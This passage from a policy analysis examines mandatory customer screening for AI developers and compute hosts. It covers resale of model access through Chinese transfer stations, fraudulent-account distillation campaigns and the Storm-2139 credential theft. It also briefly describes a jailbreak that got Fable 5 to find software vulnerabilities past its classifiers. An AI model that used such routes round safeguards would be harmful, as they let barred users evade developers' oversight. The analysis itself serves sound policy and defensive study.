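A million checks at $2 each cost $2 million. The company also wrongly refuses about 5,000 honest applicants, who lose $5 million between them. The total cost is about $7 million, so the duty is well worth having. The cost per wrongdoer stopped is roughly $233,000, which is the figure to compare across companies to find the cheapest cost avoider.

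The company itself would pay the $2 million and lose 5,000 paying customers, while most of the $30 million would go to people it has never dealt with. Without a legal duty to screen, it might reasonably decide not to check anyone.

If 53 of the 60 refused wrongdoers got help elsewhere, a displacement of about 0.88, the check would stop only seven and prevent $7 million of harm, about the same as its cost. With any more displacement, the duty would do more harm than good. The benefit would also disappear if each wrongful refusal cost $5,600 instead of $1,000, or if the company wrongly refused 2.8 percent of honest applicants instead of 0.5 percent.

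Only about 60 of the roughly 5,060 people refused, or 1.2 percent, are wrongdoers. The check catches most wrongdoers and wrongly refuses just 0.5 percent of honest applicants, but honest applicants outnumber wrongdoers by 9,999 to 1, so about 5,000 of them are refused. Catching all 100 wrongdoers would raise their share of refusals to only 2 percent. If the check still caught 60, wrongdoers would make up at least half of those refused only if the company wrongly refused no more than about 6 in every 100,000 honest applicants.

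A refusal is therefore very weak evidence of wrongdoing, and a company that passed its list of refused applicants to the police or to other sellers would mostly be spreading false accusations. The weakness of this evidence is also a reason to allow appeals. Suppose a second review costs $50 per refusal and clears nine out of ten honest applicants. It would cost about $250,000 in total and save those applicants about $4.5 million. But the reviewers would have to be accurate. If they also cleared six of the 60 wrongdoers, three more wrongdoers would succeed, cancelling $3 million of that saving.

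Checking fewer customers can help even more, as with the size threshold that Egan and Heim propose for compute hosts. Suppose the 10,000 largest customers in the example included 80 of the 100 wrongdoers. Checking only these customers would prevent $24 million of harm at a cost of about $70,000, or about $3.5 million if checking or wrongly refusing a large customer cost fifty times as much. A size threshold makes sense for finding a company that is training a powerful model, because training needs a great deal of computing power, although the company might split the work between hosts to stay below the threshold. It is much less useful against someone who wants help with a weapon, since a few dozen requests may be enough.

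### Rare disasters

Now suppose that only one applicant in a million is a wrongdoer, but that this person would cause $1 billion of harm. The check has a 60 percent chance of catching the wrongdoer and, with displacement still at 0.5, a 30 percent chance of preventing the harm. The expected benefit is $300 million, while the cost is still about $7 million. The duty remains worthwhile until displacement reaches almost 0.99, even though the company would refuse more than 8,000 honest applicants for every wrongdoer it caught.

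The benefit of screening depends on the expected harm per applicant, q multiplied by H, so the low success rate is not in itself an objection. The expected harm was $100 in the original example and is $1,000 here. If wrongdoers were a hundred times rarer but each did a hundred times more harm, the benefit would stay the same.

This reasoning can be abused, since a large enough H will justify almost any check. The other numbers also probably wouldn't stay the same. Someone capable of causing $1 billion of harm is probably better than most at passing checks and finding other suppliers. If the check had only a 10 percent chance of catching this person and displacement were 0.95, the expected benefit would fall to $5 million, less than the cost. Anyone who uses a possible disaster to justify a check therefore has to show both that the disaster would be terrible and that the check would stop the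 kind of person who could cause it.

### Do the unknown numbers matter?

A sceptic could fairly object that nobody knows these numbers for AI. No one has counted the wrongdoers among a developer's customers, estimates of the harm could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and the evidence on displacement is anecdotal. So almost anyone could choose figures that support the conclusion they already wanted.

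One reply is that a legislature choosing between companies only needs to rank them, and the ranking may stay the same even if the estimates are far off. Take two imaginary companies, Alpha and Beta, with the same million applicants. Alpha's figures are the ones from the example. Beta has less information about the applicants and is easier to avoid, but its check costs less.

| | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|
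| Share of wrongdoers caught | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Displacement | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Share of all harm prevented | 30% | 3% |
| Cost per applicant, including wrongful refusals | $7 | $1 |
| Net benefit at $100 of expected harm per applicant | $23 | $2 |

A duty on Alpha is worthwhile if the expected harm per applicant is above about $23, and a duty on Beta is worthwhile if it is above about $33. Whenever either duty is worthwhile, Alpha's produces the larger net benefit. The legislature could therefore be wrong by a factor of a thousand about the number of wrongdoers and the harm they do and still choose the right company. It would need better estimates only to decide whether to require screening at all.

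The reply works for these figures, but if the check at Beta were cheaper, the ranking could depend on the expected harm. Even with these figures, the ranking is only robust to errors that affect both companies equally. For example, Beta would become the better choice if Alpha's displacement alone were above 0.85 instead of 0.5, and displacement is the number with the weakest evidence.

Displacement at one company also depends on what the others do. Suppose Beta resells Alpha's model and most of the people Alpha refuses go to Beta, so Alpha's displacement is 0.9. A duty on Alpha alone would then prevent $6 million of harm at a cost of $7 million, and a legislature that assessed the companies separately would not impose that duty. If a duty on Beta brought Alpha's displacement back down to 0.5, the two duties together would prevent at least $30 million of harm for about $8 million.

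Legal scholars have found the same difficulty in finance, where several banks, law firms and accountants may work on one deal. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, traces gaps in US securities law to the way these firms divide the work, and suggests reforms that would make them cooperate. For AI, this means that an estimate of displacement at one company is of little use without a list of the other companies that are screening.

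## How barred buyers get access through middlemen

Displacement depends on what else a refused buyer can find for sale. The best evidence comes from China, where Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models but many others sell access to them. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants make their living selling access to Claude and ChatGPT. Their customers pay in yuan, and the requests go through accounts registered abroad. This is access laundering, which means obtaining a model through middlemen so that the original seller does not learn who the user is.

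### Who sells to whom

In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, traced the trade, partly through informal conversations. She found that it has three layers and that almost nobody works in all three.

The middlemen at the top are account merchants, who register or buy accounts with American developers in bulk. Other suppliers provide them with foreign phone numbers, payment methods and, where a developer asks for identity documents, real people willing to complete the identity check.

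Transfer stations buy these accounts and sell access to them. A customer pays through WeChat or Alipay and sends requests to the station, which forwards them under one of its own accounts and returns the answers. The developer sees the station's location and whatever name is on the account.

The customers include programmers, university staff and students, firms that use the model for internal work, app builders and smaller resellers. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in April 2026 that one wholesaler supplied more than 70 smaller relays and handled over $1 million of API usage a day. The developer may sell to a merchant, who sells to the wholesaler, which sells to a relay, which sells to a student. Nobody in the chain has a commercial reason to ask who the next buyer is, and the business depends on not telling the developer.

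The market for access through middlemen is large, though many of the figures come from the sellers. CNAS found that the top reseller of Claude on Chinese shopping platforms had made more than 50,000 sales. Another operator claims over 20,000 customers, and a third claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients. Qian notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per head in April 2026. Relays may explain some of that, since a CNAS scan found them concentrated in Singapore and Hong Kong.

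Payment companies could in principle block payments to these middlemen. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 of these services and found that 40 also took cryptocurrency, so pressure on ordinary payment companies would leave many of them with another way to get paid. Chainalysis, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency payments, also found that payments from wallets it suspects are Chinese rise after American model launches, but it could not confirm the reason.

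Transfer stations are not legal in China either. According to Qian, AI services there must register and pass a security assessment, but the authorities rarely bother with small operators and have little interest in keeping Chinese programmers away from American models. Jiang (2026) reported in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* that the Ministry of State Security has warned programmers about data leaks through relays. The warning does not require sellers to check their customers.

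### Why the access is so cheap

Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text. Qian found that transfer stations usually charge one yuan, roughly 14 US cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens, and she puts the discount at 70 to 90 percent. American models can compete with Chinese ones at these prices. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts Claude Opus 4.8 at $7.50 per million output tokens from a reputable relay, compared with $4.20 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

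A reseller that paid the official price would lose money on every sale. Qian says the stations avoid this by getting their supply cheaply, through promotional credit, educational discounts and flat-price subscriptions that several users share. Some accounts also run on stolen payment cards, though she could not establish how many. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard that found a similar mixture of free trials and card fraud.

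The second explanation is that customers don't always get the model they paid for. The third is that the station keeps a copy of every request and answer and can sell these logs. Logs of a coding assistant at work are good training data, and several Chinese developers have said that the real profit comes from the logs. Qian could not verify that operators sell them systematically, although collections of Claude's reasoning circulate online with no clear origin.

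If the stations do sell their logs, a laboratory could use them to distil Claude without holding an account or writing a prompt. Customer screening by the developer would therefore miss the laboratory. The requests would come from many unconnected customers doing real work, so they would lack the repetition that normally reveals a distillation campaign.

### What the buyers actually receive

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the services deliver what they advertise. They searched the code behind academic papers and found 17 unauthorised services that 187 papers had used. Individuals who do not properly disclose their identities run 15 of the services.

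The researchers then tested three of the services in depth, with eight models from each. They put a fixed set of questions to each of the 24 offerings and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven did not match the advertised model. At two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 answered like a small open-weight Chinese model. The method seems sound, since it was right 96 percent of the time on substitutions the researchers had set up themselves.

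In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, which would make little sense as fraud. The study also found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of medical exam questions correctly through Google but only about 37 percent through the three services. Qian cites this as evidence of swapping, but the closest match at all three services was Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, though one match was loose. Something other than swapping may therefore explain the lower scores, and Zhang and colleagues say that performance tests alone cannot identify the cause.

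The audit is mildly good news for screening. A refused wrongdoer who goes to a transfer station may pay for a frontier model and get one that anybody can download. Counting the people who find another seller would then overstate displacement, because some of them don't get the model they were refused.

### What the disclosures establish

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed count of laundered access by AI laboratories. It reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

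Anthropic says it linked the traffic to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports of the same activity from other firms. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and operated in sync, and the metadata led to particular researchers. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw nearly half the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

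The middlemen did not hide everything, but Anthropic had already answered millions of the users' requests by the time it knew who they were. Readers have to take Anthropic's identification of the users largely on trust, because the company is the injured party and has not published the underlying records.

A larger case followed in June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic blamed Alibaba for 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer with a coding assistant could easily exceed in a morning. Some accounts must have been much busier than others, but a limit on each account's use would have to be very low to stop a campaign spread across so many accounts. By then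 Anthropic had already barred Chinese-owned subsidiaries, and it had begun asking some users for identity documents in April.

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The routes they list are developers' own APIs, cloud providers, routing services that obscure the user's details, transfer stations, and premium subscriptions that companies buy in bulk and share among their staff.

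The agencies say which models and skills DeepSeek and Moonshot each targeted, but they don't give their evidence. At least one detail looks wrong, because they list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, and Anthropic didn't release it until late September 2025. This apparent error does little to refute the accusation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the other details.

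The agencies urged American AI companies to detect suspicious patterns, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with each other. None of these recommendations would require resellers to identify their customers. Altered answers could also reach people who aren't distilling, since a transfer station may send a student's homework through the same account as a laboratory's prompts.

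Later that month, the security firm Team Cymru reported on a scan for relay servers. The firm confirmed 10,867 relays from eight days of scanning data, and its count later passed 80,000 (Markovic, 2026). *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) used the lower count, while Markovic's headline for Help Net Security used the higher one.

Neither number is a count of businesses, because one operator can run many servers, and Qian mentions programmers who have built their own relays to avoid giving their data to a station. In one cluster that Team Cymru examined, just over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, or about 13 per relay, so many of these relays may be small.

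The scan reveals even less about what people used the relays for. Seventeen relays that connected directly to Anthropic sent it 58 times as much data as they received from it. Team Cymru could not read the prompts and said only that so much outgoing data could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. Ordinary programming could produce the same pattern, because a coding assistant may send long files and the earlier conversation with every request and get back only a few lines.

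### A few laboratories or a mass market

Qian sees the laboratories that extract American models through proxies as a handful of customers in a market that would exist without them. She objects that Anthropic's February disclosure and an April 2026 White House memo both treat proxies as something a few laboratories designed for that extraction. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, agrees with her and calls the distillation campaigns "just an offshoot" of the proxy market.

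Some of the evidence fits either explanation. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, and it interpreted the mixing as camouflage. According to Qian, serving those customers was the network's actual business. Her criticism is a little unfair to Anthropic, which did say that the laboratories buy from commercial resellers. CNAS agrees with her that a broad customer base sustains the infrastructure. Knowing the laboratories' share of the total traffic would do much to settle the question, but neither side gives a figure.

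If the laboratories were paying for most of the network, sanctions against six companies might shut down much of it. If students and programmers are paying for it, it would survive, and the laboratories could return under other names. Uren expects sellers to adapt to anything short of an outright ban, so even a well-targeted penalty on distillers would let everyone else keep using the network.

If Qian is right, a tighter check would mostly catch people who want help with their code and are barred because of where they live. Refusing them would prevent much less harm, on average, than refusals from a check that mostly caught attackers.

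She also argues that a terrorist could plausibly reach a model by the same route as a blocked programmer, which is the point in her argument with the widest implications. But she overstates it when she writes that the proxy operator controls inference, the running of the model. If the proxy really passes the request on, the developer or a cloud provider still runs the model and, as CNAS points out, still sees the prompt. It can therefore refuse an obviously dangerous request even if it cannot identify the sender.

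### Stolen accounts

One well-documented case of harm through unauthorised resale appears unrelated to distillation. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 over access to the Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four developers of the group's tools, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Members collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to get into the customers' accounts. According to CNAS, the group resold the access for making deepfake images of people without their consent.

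Microsoft (2025) sued under federal racketeering law and Virginia law in its amended complaint. Its claims are still allegations, but a court found them strong enough to grant a preliminary injunction, and The Record reports that Microsoft seized a website connected to the group. Some members then began blaming one another, and Microsoft said the disruption had helped it investigate further. It was also preparing to refer the case to criminal authorities in the US and abroad.

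Storm-2139 used accounts that belonged to real customers, so a better identity check at sign-up would not have stopped it. Only monitoring can reveal that somebody else has started using an account.

### Where nobody had to ask

US law prohibits parts of this trade. For example, CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud. But a law against lying to developers does not require them to verify what customers tell them.

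Export controls don't fill the gap either. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that they do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department does not treat API access to a model as a controlled item, so putting a transfer station on the department's trade blacklist might not stop American companies from serving it.

In the table, a duty means a legal obligation under US law to find out who the final user is.

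| Route | Who saw the user | Who could refuse | Did either have a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account from a merchant, used directly with the developer | The merchant | The developer | No, though the developer checks some customers by choice |
| A transfer station that uses the developer's API | The station | The station, or the developer if it recognises the account | No |
| A transfer station that uses a cloud provider | The station | The station or the cloud provider | No |
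| A small relay that buys from a wholesaler | The relay | The relay, the wholesaler or the company running the model | No |
| A lawful routing service | The routing service, at least as an account | The routing service or the company running the model | No, and the routing service need not share what it knows |
| Premium subscriptions that a company's staff share | The company that bought them | The developer | No |
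| Stolen credentials, as in the Storm-2139 case | The group reselling the access | Microsoft, or the real customer by cancelling the credentials | No, and a check at sign-up would have found only the real customer |

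## Model developers and their direct customers

A developer that sells access to its own model gets nearly all the information about the buyer that screening can use. A cloud provider may know as much about its own customers, but only the developer can retrain the model or decide to sell two versions of it.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and Anthropic tells the user.

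Anthropic said at launch that its classifiers switched users to a weaker model in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Many of those users had asked for nothing harmful, because Anthropic had set the classifiers to catch borderline requests. But a slightly worse answer harms a student much less than losing the account would. A developer that can fall back on a weaker model can therefore tolerate far more false alarms than a company that can only turn the customer away.

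Anthropic also keeps the data from Fable and Mythos conversations for 30 days to find attacks visible only across many requests. It concedes that this policy has "real costs" in its dealings with customers.

The safeguards cover both distillation and cyberattacks, but Anthropic has a stronger commercial reason to stop distillation, which helps its competitors, than cyberattacks, which mostly hurt third parties. It also has a commercial reason to loosen its cyber and biology classifiers, because security staff and scientists complain about them, and these paying customers can switch to a rival.

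Self-interest only partly explains developers' safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before the launch, and made the safeguards stricter than in any earlier release even though it expected complaints. Concern for its reputation may account for some of this. But Anthropic chose how strict to be, and it could loosen the safeguards if a rival released a more permissive model.

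### Who may open an account

Anthropic bars companies with more than half their ownership in places like China, regardless of how they plan to use its models. Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) quotes an observer who called this the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also cited distillation and competition with American companies as dangers.

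The ownership test is looser than the one US banks use. A Singapore firm passes if a Chinese company owns exactly half of it. A firm owned entirely by a Chinese citizen also passes, because the test counts only stakes held by companies. A bank would have to record that citizen as an owner. Anthropic could still refuse both firms under the rule's broader wording about control.

Identity checks started at OpenAI. In April 2025, Singh reported in Business Standard that OpenAI was considering requiring an ID check from organisations that wanted certain future models. One ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, so someone selling accounts could have used the same willing person about four times a year. OpenAI now limits each person to one account or organisation, which at least makes the seller find more people.

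Anthropic began asking some users for ID in April 2026. It may ask when a user tries to reach certain capabilities or during a routine check. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the document and the selfie, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal. OpenAI gives people who fail its check less recourse. Its staff cannot override a result or explain it further, and only some versions of the check allow a retry or an appeal. These limits are a defect because most people who fail a check are probably honest.

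### Stricter checks for more dangerous work

OpenAI and Anthropic check customers more thoroughly for more dangerous capabilities, rather than asking every customer for a passport, which would mostly inconvenience people with harmless questions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

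OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the difference using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.5 refused to write code to exploit the flaw for a user with an ordinary account. For a verified member of the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, it wrote the code and a vulnerable server to try it on, but would not help attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to fewer customers after a stronger check, prepared that attack and tested it on a practice server. OpenAI says this version is mainly more permissive and not much more capable, so the check determines how much of the model's existing ability a customer may use.

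Anthropic has had three tiers since October 2026. Anthropic sets the following conditions for security work on an organisation's own systems:

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | What Anthropic asks for | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification and a description of the work | None by default | Two days |
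| Red Team | Authorised attacks on computer systems, writing attack tools | Organisations | Evidence of a real testing team or business, plus background checks on staff | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a review in collaboration with the US government | 25 | None |

All three tiers include recent Mythos models, so an independent researcher can apply to use one with an ID document and an account of their work. Ordinary customers still get Fable. Biologists can get access to the newest version, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, through a separate life sciences programme.

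The requirements for background checks and device controls are weaker than they look, because each organisation attests to its own compliance and a dishonest one could lie. The rules on credentials are more useful. Programs normally log in with an API key, which works like a password and can be used by anyone who steals it. Anthropic requires Defense customers to replace their keys at least every seven days, and requires customers in the higher tiers to turn keys off altogether. These rules address the kind of theft behind the Storm-2139 case.

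In biology, OpenAI relies more on the researcher's institution. Its *Trusted access for biology research* limits customers to work that their institution has authorised and that their application describes. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also considers an institution's biosafety and security controls. This makes sense because verifying a researcher's identity doesn't show whether their laboratory is safe.

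Selective access also gives developers power over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that a security firm's competitive position now depends partly on which models it can get. Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security, which finds and fixes flaws in code, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the product could run on Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore has a conflict of interest when it decides whether some of its competitors in security can use its best model. A legal duty to screen could come with published criteria and an outside appeal, which a private programme doesn't have to offer.

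A more basic weakness of tiered access is that it relies on the classifiers to keep ordinary customers away from the dangerous abilities, since those customers pass only a light check or none. Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government decided that the classifiers weren't keeping them away.

### The June 2026 export controls

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

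Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The company immediately needed a licence to give any "foreign person", including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

A foreign person here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. Two Canadian engineers at the same company in Seattle might share an office, an internet address and an email domain, but if one had a green card and the other a temporary work visa, the letter barred only the visa holder. Anthropic could not reliably tell such people apart, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

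Anthropic's identity checks would not have helped much even if every user had gone through them. A driver's licence, which Anthropic accepts, usually doesn't show citizenship, and a Canadian passport doesn't show whether the holder has a green card. Business verification covers the company and the person applying, not the hundreds of staff who may use the account.

On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Four days later, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

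The two sides disagree about why the export controls were necessary. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's version from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards, and that the administration turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau at Commerce, told Congress that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that no other departments had conducted a review, and said that the law didn't require one.

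In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As it understood the technique, the user asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and the model found a few minor ones that were already known. In a later account, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 had also, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but said that every other model it tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

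Anthropic's version is more specific, and outsiders could check it if they had the Amazon report. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within Commerce, tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Kessler named the same centre when Congress asked who in the department assesses such risks. If Anthropic describes the centre's view correctly, it is hard to see what evaluation could have justified the letter. Politics may have played a part, since the Pentagon was already in a public fight with Anthropic over limits on military use. But that fight doesn't show how severe the jailbreak was, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its severity because the government had just banned its product.

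Even on the government's account, the remedy didn't fit the problem, because a trick that gets past the classifiers works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Anthropic eventually solved the problem without regard to nationality, by training a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. The government then restored everyone's access.

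### Is answering a prompt an export?

US export controls cover "technology" as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. If Anthropic gave a foreign engineer the parameters of Fable 5, the rule would probably apply. But a customer only sends prompts and receives answers, while the parameters stay on the servers.

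In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, cited by Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export unless the user receives the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill would have little purpose if Commerce already had that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply from Commerce, that distillation lets a user extract a model's abilities through its answers, so access amounts to release. But under the existing rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs does not count as a release, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests Commerce could instead argue that certain answers are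 themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed for a cyberattack. But the letter named the two models, not any particular answers.

In the letter, Commerce also relied on a provision about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners, including Canadians. Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but he wrote that the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and the text makes Commerce's case look weak.

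Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the letter. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question. A legislature that wants developers to screen remote users would do better to say so explicitly than to rely on the word "export". FinCEN similarly needed clearer authority for its reports on house sales.

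### A duty without the means to meet it

Under the letter, Anthropic could either serve foreigners and break the law or serve nobody. Serving nobody is the extreme case of the over-refusal that Hamdani expected from strict liability. Legion, which nobody had accused of anything, told the court that losing the model was eroding its viability as a business.

A developer could build the missing nationality check if given time. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic soon changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. FinCEN gave closing agents well over a year between its final rule and the first sales they had to report, and their form was far simpler than a worldwide nationality check. The emergency order, with its 90-minute deadline, shows that a screening duty should include a notice period, but it would be unfair to judge all mandatory screening by it.

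The exemption of 26 June is the more useful precedent. The first customers to regain access to Mythos 5 were organisations that had already been vetted. Commerce trusted them enough to let their foreign employees use the model too, so access no longer depended on each user's nationality. The administration had also reportedly asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a smaller group of approved organisations first.

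Rasser would give the government more options than leaving a model alone or shutting it down. Under his proposal, a narrow jailbreak would call for a patch and monitoring, and a moderate increase in the risk of misuse would call for narrower access and better logs. Only an acute threat would justify an emergency order, which would lapse without independent confirmation. The response to a moderate increase in risk depends on customer screening, because a developer can't limit access to trusted users unless it knows who they are.

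### The case for a duty on developers

The developer is the strongest candidate for main screener. It has all four kinds of signal about its direct customers, and it can stop one request without closing the account. Few companies can train a model like Mythos, so a regulator would have few to supervise. Many of the systems needed for screening already exist, and making screening compulsory for the most dangerous capabilities should add only a modest cost.

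A developer also influences sales it doesn't make itself, because it decides which cloud providers may offer its model and on what terms. When Anthropic introduced 30-day retention, for example, it applied the rule to traffic on other companies' platforms as well as its own. A law could require developers to write customer checks into their contracts with cloud providers.

A duty to screen customers should apply to every developer with comparable models, since a refused customer could otherwise go to another developer. It should cover only capabilities that are hard to get elsewhere. Anthropic found in tests that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could reproduce everything in the Amazon report, so a check that kept people from using Fable 5 for those tasks would have prevented almost no harm. Dangerous capabilities that are hard to get one year may be freely available the next,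 so the list of capabilities that require a check would need frequent revision.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a leading bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would not require model developers to screen their customers. It would require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. The plan would have to include risk thresholds, outside assessment, protection of the model's parameters and responses to serious incidents. Developers could include customer screening voluntarily. The regulator might also try to require it, because the bill describes the listed items as a minimum, but a court could read the regulator's power to add requirements as narrowly as the Texas judge read FinCEN's.

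An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to show powerful models to the government before release and to work with officials on choosing "trusted partners" for early access. The scheme is voluntary and does not cover who may buy a model afterwards.

The main objection to relying on developers is that they no longer know who the user is once another company makes the sale. They deal with this at the top tiers by restricting such sales. OpenAI forbids members of its cyber programme to resell their access or build it into products for outside users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* adds that OpenAI's more permissive models may come with limits on third-party platforms, where the company knows less about the user and the purpose. Anthropic lets approved security firms use its models on behalf of clients, but does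 not yet approve products in which clients can write their own prompts.

Those restrictions are practical because the programmes are small. Applying them to Anthropic's ordinary models would endanger the nearly half of its revenue that comes through cloud providers. Some of those providers also promise not to show Anthropic what their customers type.

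## Companies that rent out AI chips and servers

A model developer can screen only customers for its own models. A company that wants to train a rival model, perhaps on answers bought from a transfer station, needs chips. If it rents them, the compute host can refuse to serve it. The host supplies the machines, power and network, and the customer decides what to run.

### What a host can see

A company that rents out AI chips knows who is paying, which chips the customer has, how many, and for how long. It can also measure how much electricity the chips draw and how much data goes in and out, which can reveal the type of work. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks, and the chips exchange far more data with each other than with the outside world. Running a public chatbot involves many short requests and replies, with more traffic in the daytime than at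 night.

The host normally can't see the content of its customers' work. Customers encrypt their data, and many rent whole machines on which they control all the software. A host could demand access, but a customer with a valuable model would probably switch to another host. The host may therefore be able to tell that a customer is training a large model without knowing whether the model will translate novels or write malware. If the customer runs a chatbot, the host can't tell who is using it.

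Regulators favor having companies that rent out AI chips screen customers, partly because there are few such companies to supervise. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell more than half of the world's cloud infrastructure, and not many other firms can supply thousands of AI chips wired together. Chips are also easy to count, so a legislature can set a legal threshold by number of chips, whereas nobody has found a comparable way to measure how dangerous a prompt is.

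### The 2023 proposal

In October 2022 the US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent chips it was not allowed to buy. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* gives the example of iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the US trade blacklist, which got access to Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers and other third parties.

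Egan and Heim wanted to close this loophole and give the US government early warning of sudden advances in AI, wherever they came from. They proposed that the government agree with the industry on a threshold of computing power, high enough not to affect ordinary customers. The government would also tell hosts which records to keep and which high-risk customers to report, hire people who could run the scheme, and persuade other countries to adopt something similar.

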